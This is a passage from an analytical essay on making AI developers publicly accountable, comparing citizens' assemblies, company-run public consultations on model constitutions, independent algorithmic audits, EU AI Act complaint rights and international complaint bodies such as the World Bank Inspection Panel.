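A public standard might also make it harder for a government to race. An American president who ignored it could have to explain why to voters, some of whom would have watched fellow citizens help write it. But China's leaders don't face competitive elections, and they control the press. The American government might therefore be under more pressure to slow down than the Chinese government, and American officials who noticed this would have less reason to trust the arrangement. I think this is the most serious problem with using an assembly to reassure rival states, because even a perfectly fair lottery wouldn't solve it.

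### A council that chooses AI constitutions

Kevin Frazier, an American legal scholar, proposes a design that needs no agreement between states. Some AI companies train their models to follow a constitution, a document that sets out the model's values and rules. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Frazier calls for a People's AI Constitution Council, a representative group of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose three such constitutions. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them.

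Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose between existing constitutions rather than draft their own. Frontier labs, research nonprofits and universities could submit candidate constitutions, and so could any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, would check submissions for missing parts and undue risks, and evaluate how models trained on each constitution behave. CAISI could also call the council back and suggest amendments if AI capabilities changed enough to make a constitution inadequate. Later councils could keep, amend or replace what earlier ones had chosen.

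Since the scheme works through federal purchasing, Congress or the president would presumably have to create the council. Its decisions would bind only companies that sell to the federal government, so a company could refuse all three constitutions and sell to other customers. Frazier expects few to do so, because the contracts are lucrative and private firms may come to prefer models that meet the federal standard.

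This task suits lay members. They can read a constitution and discuss whether, for example, a model should refuse a legal but harmful request. They don't need to inspect secret code, and they have months to decide. The council would also give the public a real share of power, in the terms of Arnstein's ladder, because CAISI advises but can't make the choice itself.

The council's influence would still have limits. A company could pick whichever of the three constitutions required the least of it. If labs wrote the strongest submissions, the council might just approve documents that companies already use. The signature rule offers a way around this, but a well-funded campaign could collect 100,000 signatures much more easily than a group of disabled volunteers could. And a constitution covers how a model should behave, not how quickly a company should build the next one or how it should guard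 the model during training.

Adopting a constitution also doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. CAISI would have to test whether it does, and the government could make access for testing a condition of the same contracts.

### Linking local assemblies to the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI Governance has the broadest membership of the three designs and the least formal power. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), its backers published a white paper on 6 July 2026 to coincide with the opening of the UN Global Dialogue. They work at the university, the Ada Lovelace Institute, and two nonprofits, Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation. They modelled the track on one for climate governance, launched at the COP30 summit, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026).

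Community groups would hold assemblies on AI in many countries, and a transnational assembly might discuss the same questions. The white paper calls the links between these discussions and international institutions "docking points". In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies describes them as places where leaders commit to hearing, considering and engaging with the assemblies' conclusions.

In its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Connected by Data proposes that the Global Dialogue name questions that need wider public discussion and invite assemblies around the world to take them up and report to its 2027 session in New York. Connected by Data also asks for public participation in any system for reviewing governments' commitments. This second request might be more useful, because people who live with an AI system can often tell whether a promised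 protection has reached them.

The track doesn't rely only on lotteries. Connected by Data distinguishes short community conversations from longer community assemblies and more formal citizens' assemblies, which recruit people differently. Open meetings can reach groups that a lottery would miss. But if 50 people attend a meeting because they are worried about AI, their opinions don't show what the town thinks. Any report to the UN would need to keep results from open meetings separate from those of groups chosen by lot, or a government could use the weaker evidence to dismiss all of it.

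Local organisers would convene most of the assemblies. Connected by Data is the track's interim secretariat. In September 2026, the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, advertised workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The University of Sheffield says it provided seed funding along with the Swiss foreign ministry and two other organisations, and that much of the other work has been in kind.

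No government would have to follow the assemblies' advice. Davies hopes that social licence, audits by communities and "hard civic power" will make institutions more accountable, but these depend on people keeping up pressure after an assembly ends. Even a perfect docking point would bring public recommendations to a meeting that can't carry them out, though ministers who attend could act on them in their own countries.

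| Design | Who convenes it | What it may decide | What gives the decision force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global assembly | Somebody independent of AI companies and governments | The pace of frontier AI | Rival companies and states find it credible |
| Constitution Council | Presumably the US government | Which three constitutions qualify | Access to federal contracts |
| Citizens' Track | Local groups, linked to UN forums | What to recommend | Forums' commitment to respond, and public pressure |

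### Who controls the agenda?

A fair lottery doesn't prevent organisers from steering the result. They write the question, prepare the briefing and choose the experts, usually before the members meet. An assembly asked how the country should share the benefits of AI may never discuss whether to slow AI down.

The French government set the target for the Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020. It asked the convention's 150 members how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level. A governance committee set the agenda and the procedures. According to *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, the prime minister named two people from think tanks as the committee's co-chairs, and they appointed 13 others from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. Citizens had two seats, which rotated between sessions. The committee also appointed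 19 technical advisers and six legal experts, who helped turn proposals into legal language.

These choices weren't necessarily biased. Members needed lawyers to help draft legislation, because President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". Three guarantors monitored the process for impartiality and reported after every session. But the government chose the people who chose the experts, so members who wanted a different perspective had to know it existed and ask for it.

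An assembly on frontier AI would have a harder time finding neutral experts. Many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them, and some independent evaluators need those companies' permission to do their work. Frazier would have experts from government and industry compile his council's training materials, with CAISI probably vetting them, so industry would help teach the people who judge its constitutions. Experts outside the companies also disagree about whether the public should worry more about loss of control or about harms such as discrimination, so even choosing a balanced list of speakers requires a judgement about what matters.

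Organisers could give members more control. They could publish the briefing beforehand and let both AI companies and their critics add objections. Members could choose some witnesses and vote to change the question if they found it too narrow. They could also hold more seats on the assembly's steering committee than the French citizens had. All of this takes time, and members new to AI may not yet know what is missing from the briefing.

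The rules of discussion also need checking. Tang describes a 2024 assembly in Taiwan on fraudulent online advertising, for which the government texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people. They deliberated at tables of ten with an AI facilitator, and a participant had to convince the other nine before an idea could go forward. This rule rewards proposals that people with different views can accept. But someone from a group that makes up 5% of the population will often be the only such person at the table, and the other nine can block an idea that matters mainly to people like her. Collecting minority opinions separately would preserve ideas that the tables reject.

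AI facilitators also introduce a conflict of interest that human ones don't. Frazier mentions the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind that helps large groups find statements they can agree on. If an assembly on AI used such a tool, a company under discussion could supply the software that summarises members' opinions of that company. Organisers could use a model from a company with no stake in the decision, keep the full transcripts and let members correct any summary before they vote on it.

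## The case for public consultation run by AI companies

A citizens' assembly on AI takes months to recruit and brief, with no guarantee that anyone will act on its report. AI companies could move much faster because they are already in contact with hundreds of millions of people and can train their next model on what those people tell them without waiting for a law.

A company that trains its models on a written constitution can let the public write part of it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that written principles give the public a direct way to steer a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that people can read and debate such principles. The main alternative is to train a model on ratings from paid workers, whose reasons are much harder for outsiders to see.

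### Landemore's three-tier plan

The fullest statement of this position comes from Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay of August 2026. She would rather hold assemblies in person around the world, but she thinks there may not be time. She therefore asks the heads of AI companies to start with the fastest method and let slower ones improve on it:

1. AI models ask people everywhere what they want the technology to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models combine the answers into an interim draft within months, and can report separately on regions that disagree.
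2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with help from AI facilitators, and correct the reasons that the models gave.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums. A final global assembly, which the UN would convene, can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The first tier depends on how many users the companies have. OpenAI passed a billion monthly ChatGPT users in June 2026, and Google and Meta report similar numbers for their assistants. No court could enforce the final document. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but campaigners can still cite against them.

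She acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, and the models that combine their answers have their own leanings. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. A lab that used a single model to write the draft would also leave no independent record of how it arrived at the text. Several models could debate the text and leave a record of the positions they rejected, but a few labs would still control all the models.

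Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding them. But the comparison seems to work against her, since American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote, and her plan starts with the companies because there may be only a few years to act. Her second and third tiers could correct the draft sooner, but only if somebody funds them once the companies have a document they like.

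Asking more users wouldn't make the first tier representative. In Anthropic's first Public Record survey (2026), YouGov questioned nearly 52,000 Americans, including people who don't use AI. It found that 64% of respondents worried about AI taking jobs, compared with 54% of those who used AI at work every day and 70% of those who didn't use it at all. A company that consulted only daily users would therefore underestimate this worry by about ten points, however many it asked. The size of the error depends on the question, since the heaviest users supported government involvement in AI about as much as everyone else did.

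### How 1,000 Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested a small version of this idea in 2023. They turned the views of 1,002 American adults into a constitution and trained a model on it (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

A survey company recruited participants to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which its tools didn't record. The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more usable but excluded people who may be affected by AI systems without knowing it.

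Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and had to vote on 30 before writing their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but did not discuss the statements with one another.

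The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything that training couldn't achieve, such as a rule that the AI should report crimes. This left 275 statements. They chose among these using group-aware consensus, a measure that favours statements with support in every group.

Polis first sorts participants into groups according to how they voted, and in this case it found two. It then estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement, and multiplies the two estimates:

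**score = (agree₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agree₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2)**

The added 1 and 2 prevent a few votes from producing an extreme result. If only one person in a group has voted on a statement, and she agreed, the estimate for that group is 2/3 and not 1. Here is the calculation for two made-up statements:

| | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 40 of 50 | 15 of 30 | 55 of 80 | 41/52 × 16/32 ≈ 0.39 |
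| Statement Y | 30 of 50 | 24 of 30 | 54 of 80 | 31/52 × 25/32 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement X has one more supporter than Y, but Y gets the higher score because only half of group 2 supported X. A majority can't pass a statement that one of the groups strongly rejects, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule.

The protection doesn't extend to a minority that is too small or too scattered to form its own group, because Polis forms groups from voting patterns. If 50 deaf people belonged to a group of 700 and all of them opposed a rule, they would lower the group's agreement by only about seven percentage points.

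Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. To be included, a statement needed a score of at least 0.723. If both groups agreed with it at the same rate, that rate had to be about 85%, so neither X nor Y would have come close. The public constitution therefore consists of rules that few people oppose. It omits most of the questions that divided participants, which leaves the company to answer them.

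The team reworded each principle as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, a model uses these instructions to pick the better of two answers, and its choices become training data. The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability.

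Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On a second rating, the models differed by 22 points, which means the higher-scoring one would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper's text calls this rating harmlessness but its table calls it harmfulness, so it isn't clear which model the raters thought was safer.

The public model's answers to opinion questions also resembled Americans' opinions slightly less than the other model's did, across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to take sides. Participants apparently wanted an impartial model more than one that agreed with them, which a company couldn't have learned by copying opinion poll results.

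This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles itself.

The model was an experiment, but the research had one known effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. Anthropic didn't repeat the process for the new constitution it published in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote that document with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts.

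### What later consultations changed

OpenAI started with a 2023 grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes for collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support, and she mentions no resulting change to a model.

OpenAI next consulted the public on its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. It announced pilot studies in February 2025 and published results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual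 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Participants judged sample answers and were not asked to read the Model Spec, so this result does not show 80% approval of the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the AI ranker had also been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of these, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

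The consultation therefore did change a published policy, though how much is hard to say. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits many changes since 2024 to public feedback, but that feedback includes forms and published criticism as well as organised consultations. OpenAI also admits that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so a new rule may not immediately affect the answers users get.

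Anthropic's largest consultation had less effect on its rules. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how an AI interviewer asked Claude users about their hopes and fears in December 2025. The interviewer reached 80,508 people in 159 countries within seven days, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. That speed is fair evidence that Landemore's first tier is feasible. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) lists the interviews among the company's efforts to understand the public, but names no change to Claude that came from them.

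Anthropic made a more useful promise in the same July 2026 announcement. It invited the public to send in difficult questions about AI, and said it would publicly track what it does about them and admit where it falls short.

### When an AI summarises the public

Claude classified the answers from 80,508 interviews, more than any team of researchers could read in a week. Anthropic says its researchers help to check and interpret the themes that the interviewing tool finds. Still, a company's model categorised what people said about that company's industry. Even if nobody intended to mislead, the model might group a sharp complaint with milder ones and so leave it out of the results.

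Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them say it would harm a particular immigrant neighbourhood. A summariser might put these comments under "community impact", and officials would never learn which community was worried.

Something similar happened in OpenAI's own research. Participants in its 2025 study also wrote and rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these as a dataset in *CoVal*. The long version keeps about 15,000 criteria. For the short version, a language model and human reviewers reduced them to at most four compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to leave out moral and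 religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context, and the short version includes neither request.

The researchers removed conflicts deliberately, and they warn that the short version often favours dominant views. Somebody who read only that version wouldn't know that participants had disagreed about religion. Yet it predicted how a crowd would rank new answers just as well as the long version did, matching the crowd's order for 76% of pairs, against 75% for the long version and 50% for guessing. A summary can therefore lose minority opinions and still do well on a test of what most people prefer.

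Besides letting participants correct each summary, Weinberg wants independent tests of whether an AI summariser preserves rare and dissenting views as well as human readers do. Weinberg also wants public funding for open-source tools that no AI company controls. A simpler check is for people outside the company to read a random sample of the original comments. In Weinberg's example, a sample of 500 comments out of 10,000 would include about ten from people worried about the neighbourhood, enough for a careful reader to notice that the summary had left them out.

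### Who has the final word?

Claudia Chwalisz, who leads the nonprofit DemocracyNext, thinks better summaries can't fix the problem with these consultations. In a speech reported in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she argues that the labs set the agenda and often exclude key questions, that the public's input is only advisory, and that the processes fall short of established democratic standards, for example by taking place only online or filtering out people who know little about AI. She asks whether organisations can commission genuine oversight of themselves, or whether they are engaged in "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking".

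The record mostly supports her claim about the agenda. Anthropic asked people for chatbot rules, and OpenAI asked people to compare answers to prompts it had chosen. Neither company asked participants whether it should build its next model or how quickly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their work didn't cover organisational or governance decisions, and worry that it could distract from them.

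Those decisions seem to be the ones people care about. When Anthropic asked Americans what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most popular answers were to hold AI companies legally liable for harm (47%) and to put safety ahead of growth (44%). A company can't make itself legally liable by changing how it trains its chatbot. In the same survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these results, but they are poor support for a system in which companies interpret the public's wishes.

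Chwalisz is also right about who should have the final word. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public suggestions about rules that rank higher in the Model Spec, and the highest include those on catastrophic risk. Participants judged single answers and couldn't see how a permissive rule might enable mass political manipulation, so a company that followed them blindly could do real harm. That is a reasonable argument for letting somebody overrule the public on safety grounds, but it doesn't have to be the company.

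Under Bovens's definition, accountability would require the company to explain itself to the public, but most of these consultations only collect the public's views. Chwalisz still considers the experiments "important building blocks", so the question is what would have to be added to them to make companies accountable.

One answer is to have an independent organiser choose the participants, write the questions and publish the results without the company's approval. The Collective Intelligence Project gave Anthropic's experiment some independence, but five of the paper's seven authors worked at Anthropic. California already runs a more independent process. Gardels points out in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* that a state office hosts Engaged California, an online platform where residents are discussing AI's effects on work and society. He sees it as a working version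 of Landemore's second tier. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped design Engaged California, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. An outside organiser could ask whether AI development should slow down, but couldn't make a company act on the answer.

Companies could also accept a duty to respond. Within, say, 90 days of a consultation, a company would publish every recommendation, state whether it accepted each one and give its reasons. A year later it would report what it had done. OpenAI discussed some of the proposals it rejected in 2025, and Anthropic's promise about hard questions is similar. But both companies acted voluntarily and could choose which suggestions to answer. The evaluators now working inside the two companies could check the responses against internal records, if their terms allowed it. This would add little to their work and would let the public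 find out whether a company had applied an accepted rule to its model.

Binding adoption rules would be the strongest commitment. Before consulting the public, a company would promise to adopt every proposal above a certain level of support, except on grounds it had listed in advance, such as illegality or a serious safety risk. An outside panel would decide whether an exception applied. This could work for a chatbot's default behaviour, where a poor rule is usually easy to reverse.

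A binding promise to adopt what the public chooses would require a more demanding process than Anthropic's experiment, in which people voted on principles one at a time and never had to choose between them. If a company had to adopt both "be as helpful as possible" and "avoid all harm", its staff would still decide which took priority when they conflicted, so participants would need time to deliberate and rank the rules. A company that knew it would be bound might ask only questions on which it would accept any answer, so binding rules would work best if an outside organiser controlled the questions. Unless the promise was written into a law or contract, the company could withdraw it after a result it disliked.

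## The case for outside audits and a right to complain

A company chooses the questions for its own consultation, and the European Commission chooses the members of its advisory forum. Either can stop inviting participants. Supporters of outside audits and complaint rights think accountability should rest on powers that outside groups can use without being invited. With these powers, a disability group that suspected a hiring tool of discrimination could test the tool, publish the results and demand a reasoned answer.

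Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, use "contestability" to mean that outsiders can challenge a governance system's decisions and those in charge have to respond. Companies and governments all promise to serve the public interest, but people disagree about what it requires, so Cohen and Suzor want a way to keep reopening the question.

Voting and deliberation can both miss a problem that a challenge would expose. Nearly everyone wants to be free from harassment, but a majority may not recognise a form of harassment that only a small group experiences. Deliberation helps if someone on the panel knows about the problem, but a general-purpose model affects too many people for any panel to include them all. The prospect of a challenge also gives officials a reason to be careful.

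Cohen and Suzor set three conditions for contestability:

- People need to be able to organise, because few individuals have the time or money to fight a company alone. Most existing appeal procedures handle one person's complaint at a time.
- Power has to be divided, so that several bodies can check one another and none can simply dismiss its critics.
- Outsiders need information that doesn't come from the organisation they are challenging.

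OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but gave no persuasive reasons, and pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back. Cohen and Suzor conclude that a body with a simple power of removal has little incentive to explain itself. They prefer many partly independent checks, such as safety auditors whom the company can't arbitrarily dismiss and customers who can enforce promises in a contract.

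They don't want challenges to replace participation. A complaint can show that a rule has failed someone, but it gives little evidence of which rule most people would prefer.

### Who can use a safeguard?

Gaikwad and colleagues propose four questions for testing any AI rule: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. A rule that addresses only the first two helps the government see what it is doing, but affected people need answers to the last two.

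A duty on an agency is different from a right that a person can invoke. In 2024 the US government issued a policy telling federal agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and to offer an opt-out, human review and an appeal. The policy that replaced it in April 2025 kept the appeal and human oversight but dropped the notice and the opt-out. Without notice, people may not know to use the protections that remain.

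North Carolina, whose duty of notice is unenforceable, shows the same pattern. State agencies already have to keep inventories of their AI systems. The state's 2026 roadmap recommends creating a public feedback channel by December 2026 and having staff to handle escalated concerns by December 2027, but it names no law that would give anyone a right to a correction. People who apply for public assistance have a general right of appeal, which may reverse a wrong decision but won't necessarily reveal that the same software made the same mistake in hundreds of other cases.

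Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the state's AI council, who mostly blamed limited authority and staff. Offices can compile an inventory within their existing routines, while a complaints process needs new staff and usually a statute. The researchers warn that inventories and public plans may build trust in a government before people have any way to challenge it. They present this as a risk still to be tested, because most of the roadmap's deadlines have not arrived.

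Embedded evaluation does poorly on the last two questions because nobody has to investigate when a member of the public complains that an evaluator missed something.

### Auditing without permission

Outsiders can sometimes investigate an AI system without the developer's help. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) explains how to do this using evidence the system leaves in public. Eticas, an algorithm auditor founded in Spain, has published several of these investigations.

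Outside auditors might "scrape" a website by sending it many queries and recording the answers. They might create fake users, known as sock puppets, who differ in one respect, such as location. Volunteers can run scripted tests or donate records of their normal use. Auditors can also compare a system's predictions with what later happened, and interview the people it affects.

In a community-led audit, affected people help to choose the system, design the study and interpret the results. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes a study of whether ride-hailing apps treat Roma neighbourhoods worse. The auditors needed to know where those neighbourhoods were, but official records were poor because many Roma live in informal settlements and avoid government censuses. A Roma organisation that had spent years building trust supplied its own map.

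Europeans can also collect data through the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets people request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. One response reveals little about an algorithm, but several hundred people could pool their responses and look for a pattern.

Eticas' *Latest News* describes a 2026 guide to community-led audits that covers seven use cases in four countries. Six Eticas audits show what the approach can find:

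| System | Main evidence | What Eticas reported |
|---|---|---|
| VioGén, which rates the danger to women who report gender violence in Spain | Public homicide records; fieldwork with 31 women | One in seven women who sought police protection received it; police raised the system's risk score in only 5% of cases |
| RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia | Records of released prisoners; interviews | Substantial deficiencies in reliability; prisoners knew little about the system |
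| Facial recognition in life insurance | Pilot study of public photographs | Software classified people with Down syndrome less accurately |
| Uber, Cabify and Bolt in Spain | Scraped prices; interviews | Signs of price-fixing on five of eight trips |
| YouTube | Scraped search results and recommendations; two sock puppets | Thumbnails showed migrants in dehumanising ways |
| TikTok during the 2022 US midterms | Nine sock puppets; 1,620 recommended videos | Almost no political content on migration |

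The VioGén audit illustrates the method's value. Eticas asked the Spanish interior ministry to cooperate on an audit, but the ministry did not act on the request. Eticas then found the public record of women killed by their partners and hired a representative of a survivors' charity to conduct the interviews. The finding that police rarely raised a score matters because officials often defend such tools by saying a human makes the final decision.

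Public evidence can be limited, however. According to Euronews (2024), the RisCanvi auditors compared data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015, the only public dataset they could find. The system may have changed in the nine years before they published. Dribia Data Research, a data company, had meanwhile audited RisCanvi using data extracts and documentation. Its *Informe Tiresias* (2024) describes how the algorithm calculates its scores, which outsiders would have struggled to reconstruct.

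The ride-hailing results need more caution. Eight trips are a small sample, and similar prices can result from competition as well as collusion. Eticas' *(Un)Fairness in Mobility* also reports a correlation of 0.37 between price and income, which it describes as "higher fares in low-income areas". A positive correlation would normally mean the opposite, so either the sign or the description seems to be wrong. Eticas' *Adversarial Audit of ride hailing platforms* (2024) says that one partner in the study was a group that works to improve conditions for taxi workers, who compete with Uber's drivers. Taxi workers may well know where to look for abuses, but readers need to be able to check the data, as they would if Uber had paid for the study.

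Most places get even less scrutiny. Eticas counts fewer than 20 independent audits of deployed AI systems in the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

### What outsiders can't see in a frontier model

These methods would work for some questions about chatbots. Volunteers could ask a model for the same medical advice in different dialects and compare the answers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow more thorough tests because the developer can't change the model halfway through or cut off the auditor's access.

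The most serious risks are harder to study from outside. According to Eticas's guide, adversarial audits can begin only after deployment, when a system's effects become visible, and they don't conclusively assess the whole system. An outside auditor can't query a model that a company uses only internally, or tell whether the company followed its own safety rules during training or protected the model from theft. A GDPR request would return her own data but not the company's test results. An outside audit of ChatGPT would not have uncovered the Medicare breach in Australia.

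Companies can also make outside research risky. A good test may require automated queries or attempts to defeat safeguards, but a company's terms of service may forbid these, and a researcher who breaks the terms may lose her account. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), ask companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who do this research in good faith. A law could turn this promise into a right, provided it also required researchers to report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them.

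### Complaints under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives people more power to complain about a bank's software than about the frontier model it runs on. The European AI & Society Fund identifies Articles 85 and 86 as the Act's main provisions on redress. As adopted in 2024, they work as follows.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess a customer's creditworthiness and refuses her a loan. The Act classes such systems as high-risk. Article 86 lets her ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 85 lets her complain to her country's market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks whether AI systems follow the Act. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so a consumer group could do so without first finding a rejected customer.

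The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the customer to a decision or a remedy. The Fund's report therefore urged campaigners to press authorities to give complainants feedback. The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights. They can go to court if a data protection authority fails to handle their complaint or update them within three months.

General-purpose models have a separate system, in which the AI Office supervises their developers. Article 89 gives only "downstream providers", companies that build a model into their own products, a right to complain to the Office. A start-up that builds its product on an OpenAI model can file a formal complaint that OpenAI broke the rules for model developers. A person harmed by the model can write to the Office but has no right to complain under Article 89. She might instead try to persuade the Act's scientific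 panel of independent experts, which can alert the Office to a dangerous model.

The boundary is blurry because a chatbot is an AI system built on a general-purpose model. A user might be able to complain under Article 85 that the chatbot failed to disclose that it was an AI, but would have more trouble complaining that the developer never properly assessed the risk of the model helping with a cyberattack. The Act also allows consumer organisations to bring collective lawsuits under an existing EU directive when a violation harms consumers.

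The AI Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those duties apply, a complaint that a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, breaches them has little legal basis, but people can still complain about practices that the Act already bans. The Omnibus may also have changed details of the complaint procedure.

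Extending Article 89's right to complain to affected people and public-interest groups would be a modest reform. The AI Office could reject complaints that offered no evidence, as it presumably would if they came from a start-up. Its staff would have more complaints to review, but formal complaints would no longer come only from companies.

### Complaining about the World Bank

A multilateral AI monitor would need its own complaints system, because national courts usually can't review international organisations. The World Bank faced this problem after protests over its support for dams on India's Narmada river. In 1993 it created the Inspection Panel, whose three members examine whether the Bank followed its own policies. They serve one five-year term and can never work for the Bank afterwards.

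A complaint normally proceeds like this:

1. Two or more people who believe that a Bank project has harmed them, or is likely to, file a request. They must already have raised the problem with the Bank's staff.
2. The Bank's management has 21 working days to respond.
3. The Panel checks whether the request is eligible and recommends whether to investigate.
4. The Bank's board, which represents its member governments, decides whether to authorise an investigation. Since 2020 the two sides have been able to try mediation first.
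5. The Panel inspects files, interviews staff, visits the site and reports to the board.
6. Management proposes a response, and the board decides what to do.

The Panel can't order compensation or stop a project, but its investigations have had large effects. Its first case concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, from which the Bank withdrew in 1995. Twenty years later, residents near a road project in Uganda complained of sexual abuse by construction workers. The Bank cancelled its funding for the road in December 2015 and later strengthened its rules on gender-based violence. Cancelling the funding alone didn't help the girls the workers had abused, so the Bank also had to support services for them.

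The Panel can only influence projects that involve the Bank's money. In 2000 it found serious violations in a plan to resettle tens of thousands of farmers in an area of western China with Tibetan and Mongolian communities. When the Bank's board demanded changes, China withdrew its request for funding and said it would pay for the project itself.

If governments created an international body to inspect large AI training runs, a panel like the World Bank's could investigate whether the inspectors had followed their own rules. For example, it could check whether they had accepted a company's figures without making a required visit. The panel would need security clearance to read the files and would publish a redacted report. People would have to be able to complain about likely harm, as they can at the World Bank, because a complaint that had to wait for proof of a catastrophe would come too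 late to prevent it. Panel members should be barred from later jobs at both the inspection body and AI companies. Because the panel would review the inspection body rather than governments or companies, it couldn't directly make them cooperate.

### Complaining about a government

The Aarhus Convention gives people rights to environmental information, participation and justice. Any member of the public, including a foreigner or an organisation that has suffered no harm, may complain to its Compliance Committee about a government that violates these rights. The nine committee members are independent experts, although governments elect them.

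The committee first checks that the complaint is admissible and considers whether the person could have used the national courts. The government has up to five months to reply. Both sides can then speak at a hearing and comment on the committee's draft findings. The Meeting of the Parties makes the final decision on what to do, usually by consensus among the member governments but sometimes by a vote.

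Complaints have changed laws, though slowly. In 2008 the environmental law group ClientEarth complained that the EU made it too difficult for the public to challenge its decisions in EU courts. The committee agreed in 2017, but the EU resisted its findings, and governments postponed their decision for four years. The EU amended its law in October 2021, shortly before the governments endorsed the findings at their next meeting. The process took almost 13 years, far longer than the useful life of a frontier model.

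The Convention's strongest sanction is to suspend a country's special rights under the treaty. Governments imposed it on Belarus in 2021 after Belarusian authorities persecuted environmental activists and dissolved an organisation that had used the complaints procedure. Belarus left the Convention a year later.

In an AI agreement, a right to complain would let a scientist anywhere report that a government was hiding a training run or ignoring a company's violations. It would need a deadline of days for urgent cases and protection for whistleblowers, since the best evidence would come from insiders. The experience with Belarus is worrying, because an AI agreement could survive the loss of a small country but probably not the loss of the United States or China. A monitor might achieve more with findings that other governments could act on than with suspension.

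### Removing directors and rejecting budgets

ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, gave its community more direct power. When the US government gave up its oversight role in 2016, ICANN's new bylaws created the Empowered Community as a different check. It has five member groups, one each for internet addresses, country domains such as .fr, generic domains such as .com, ordinary users and governments.

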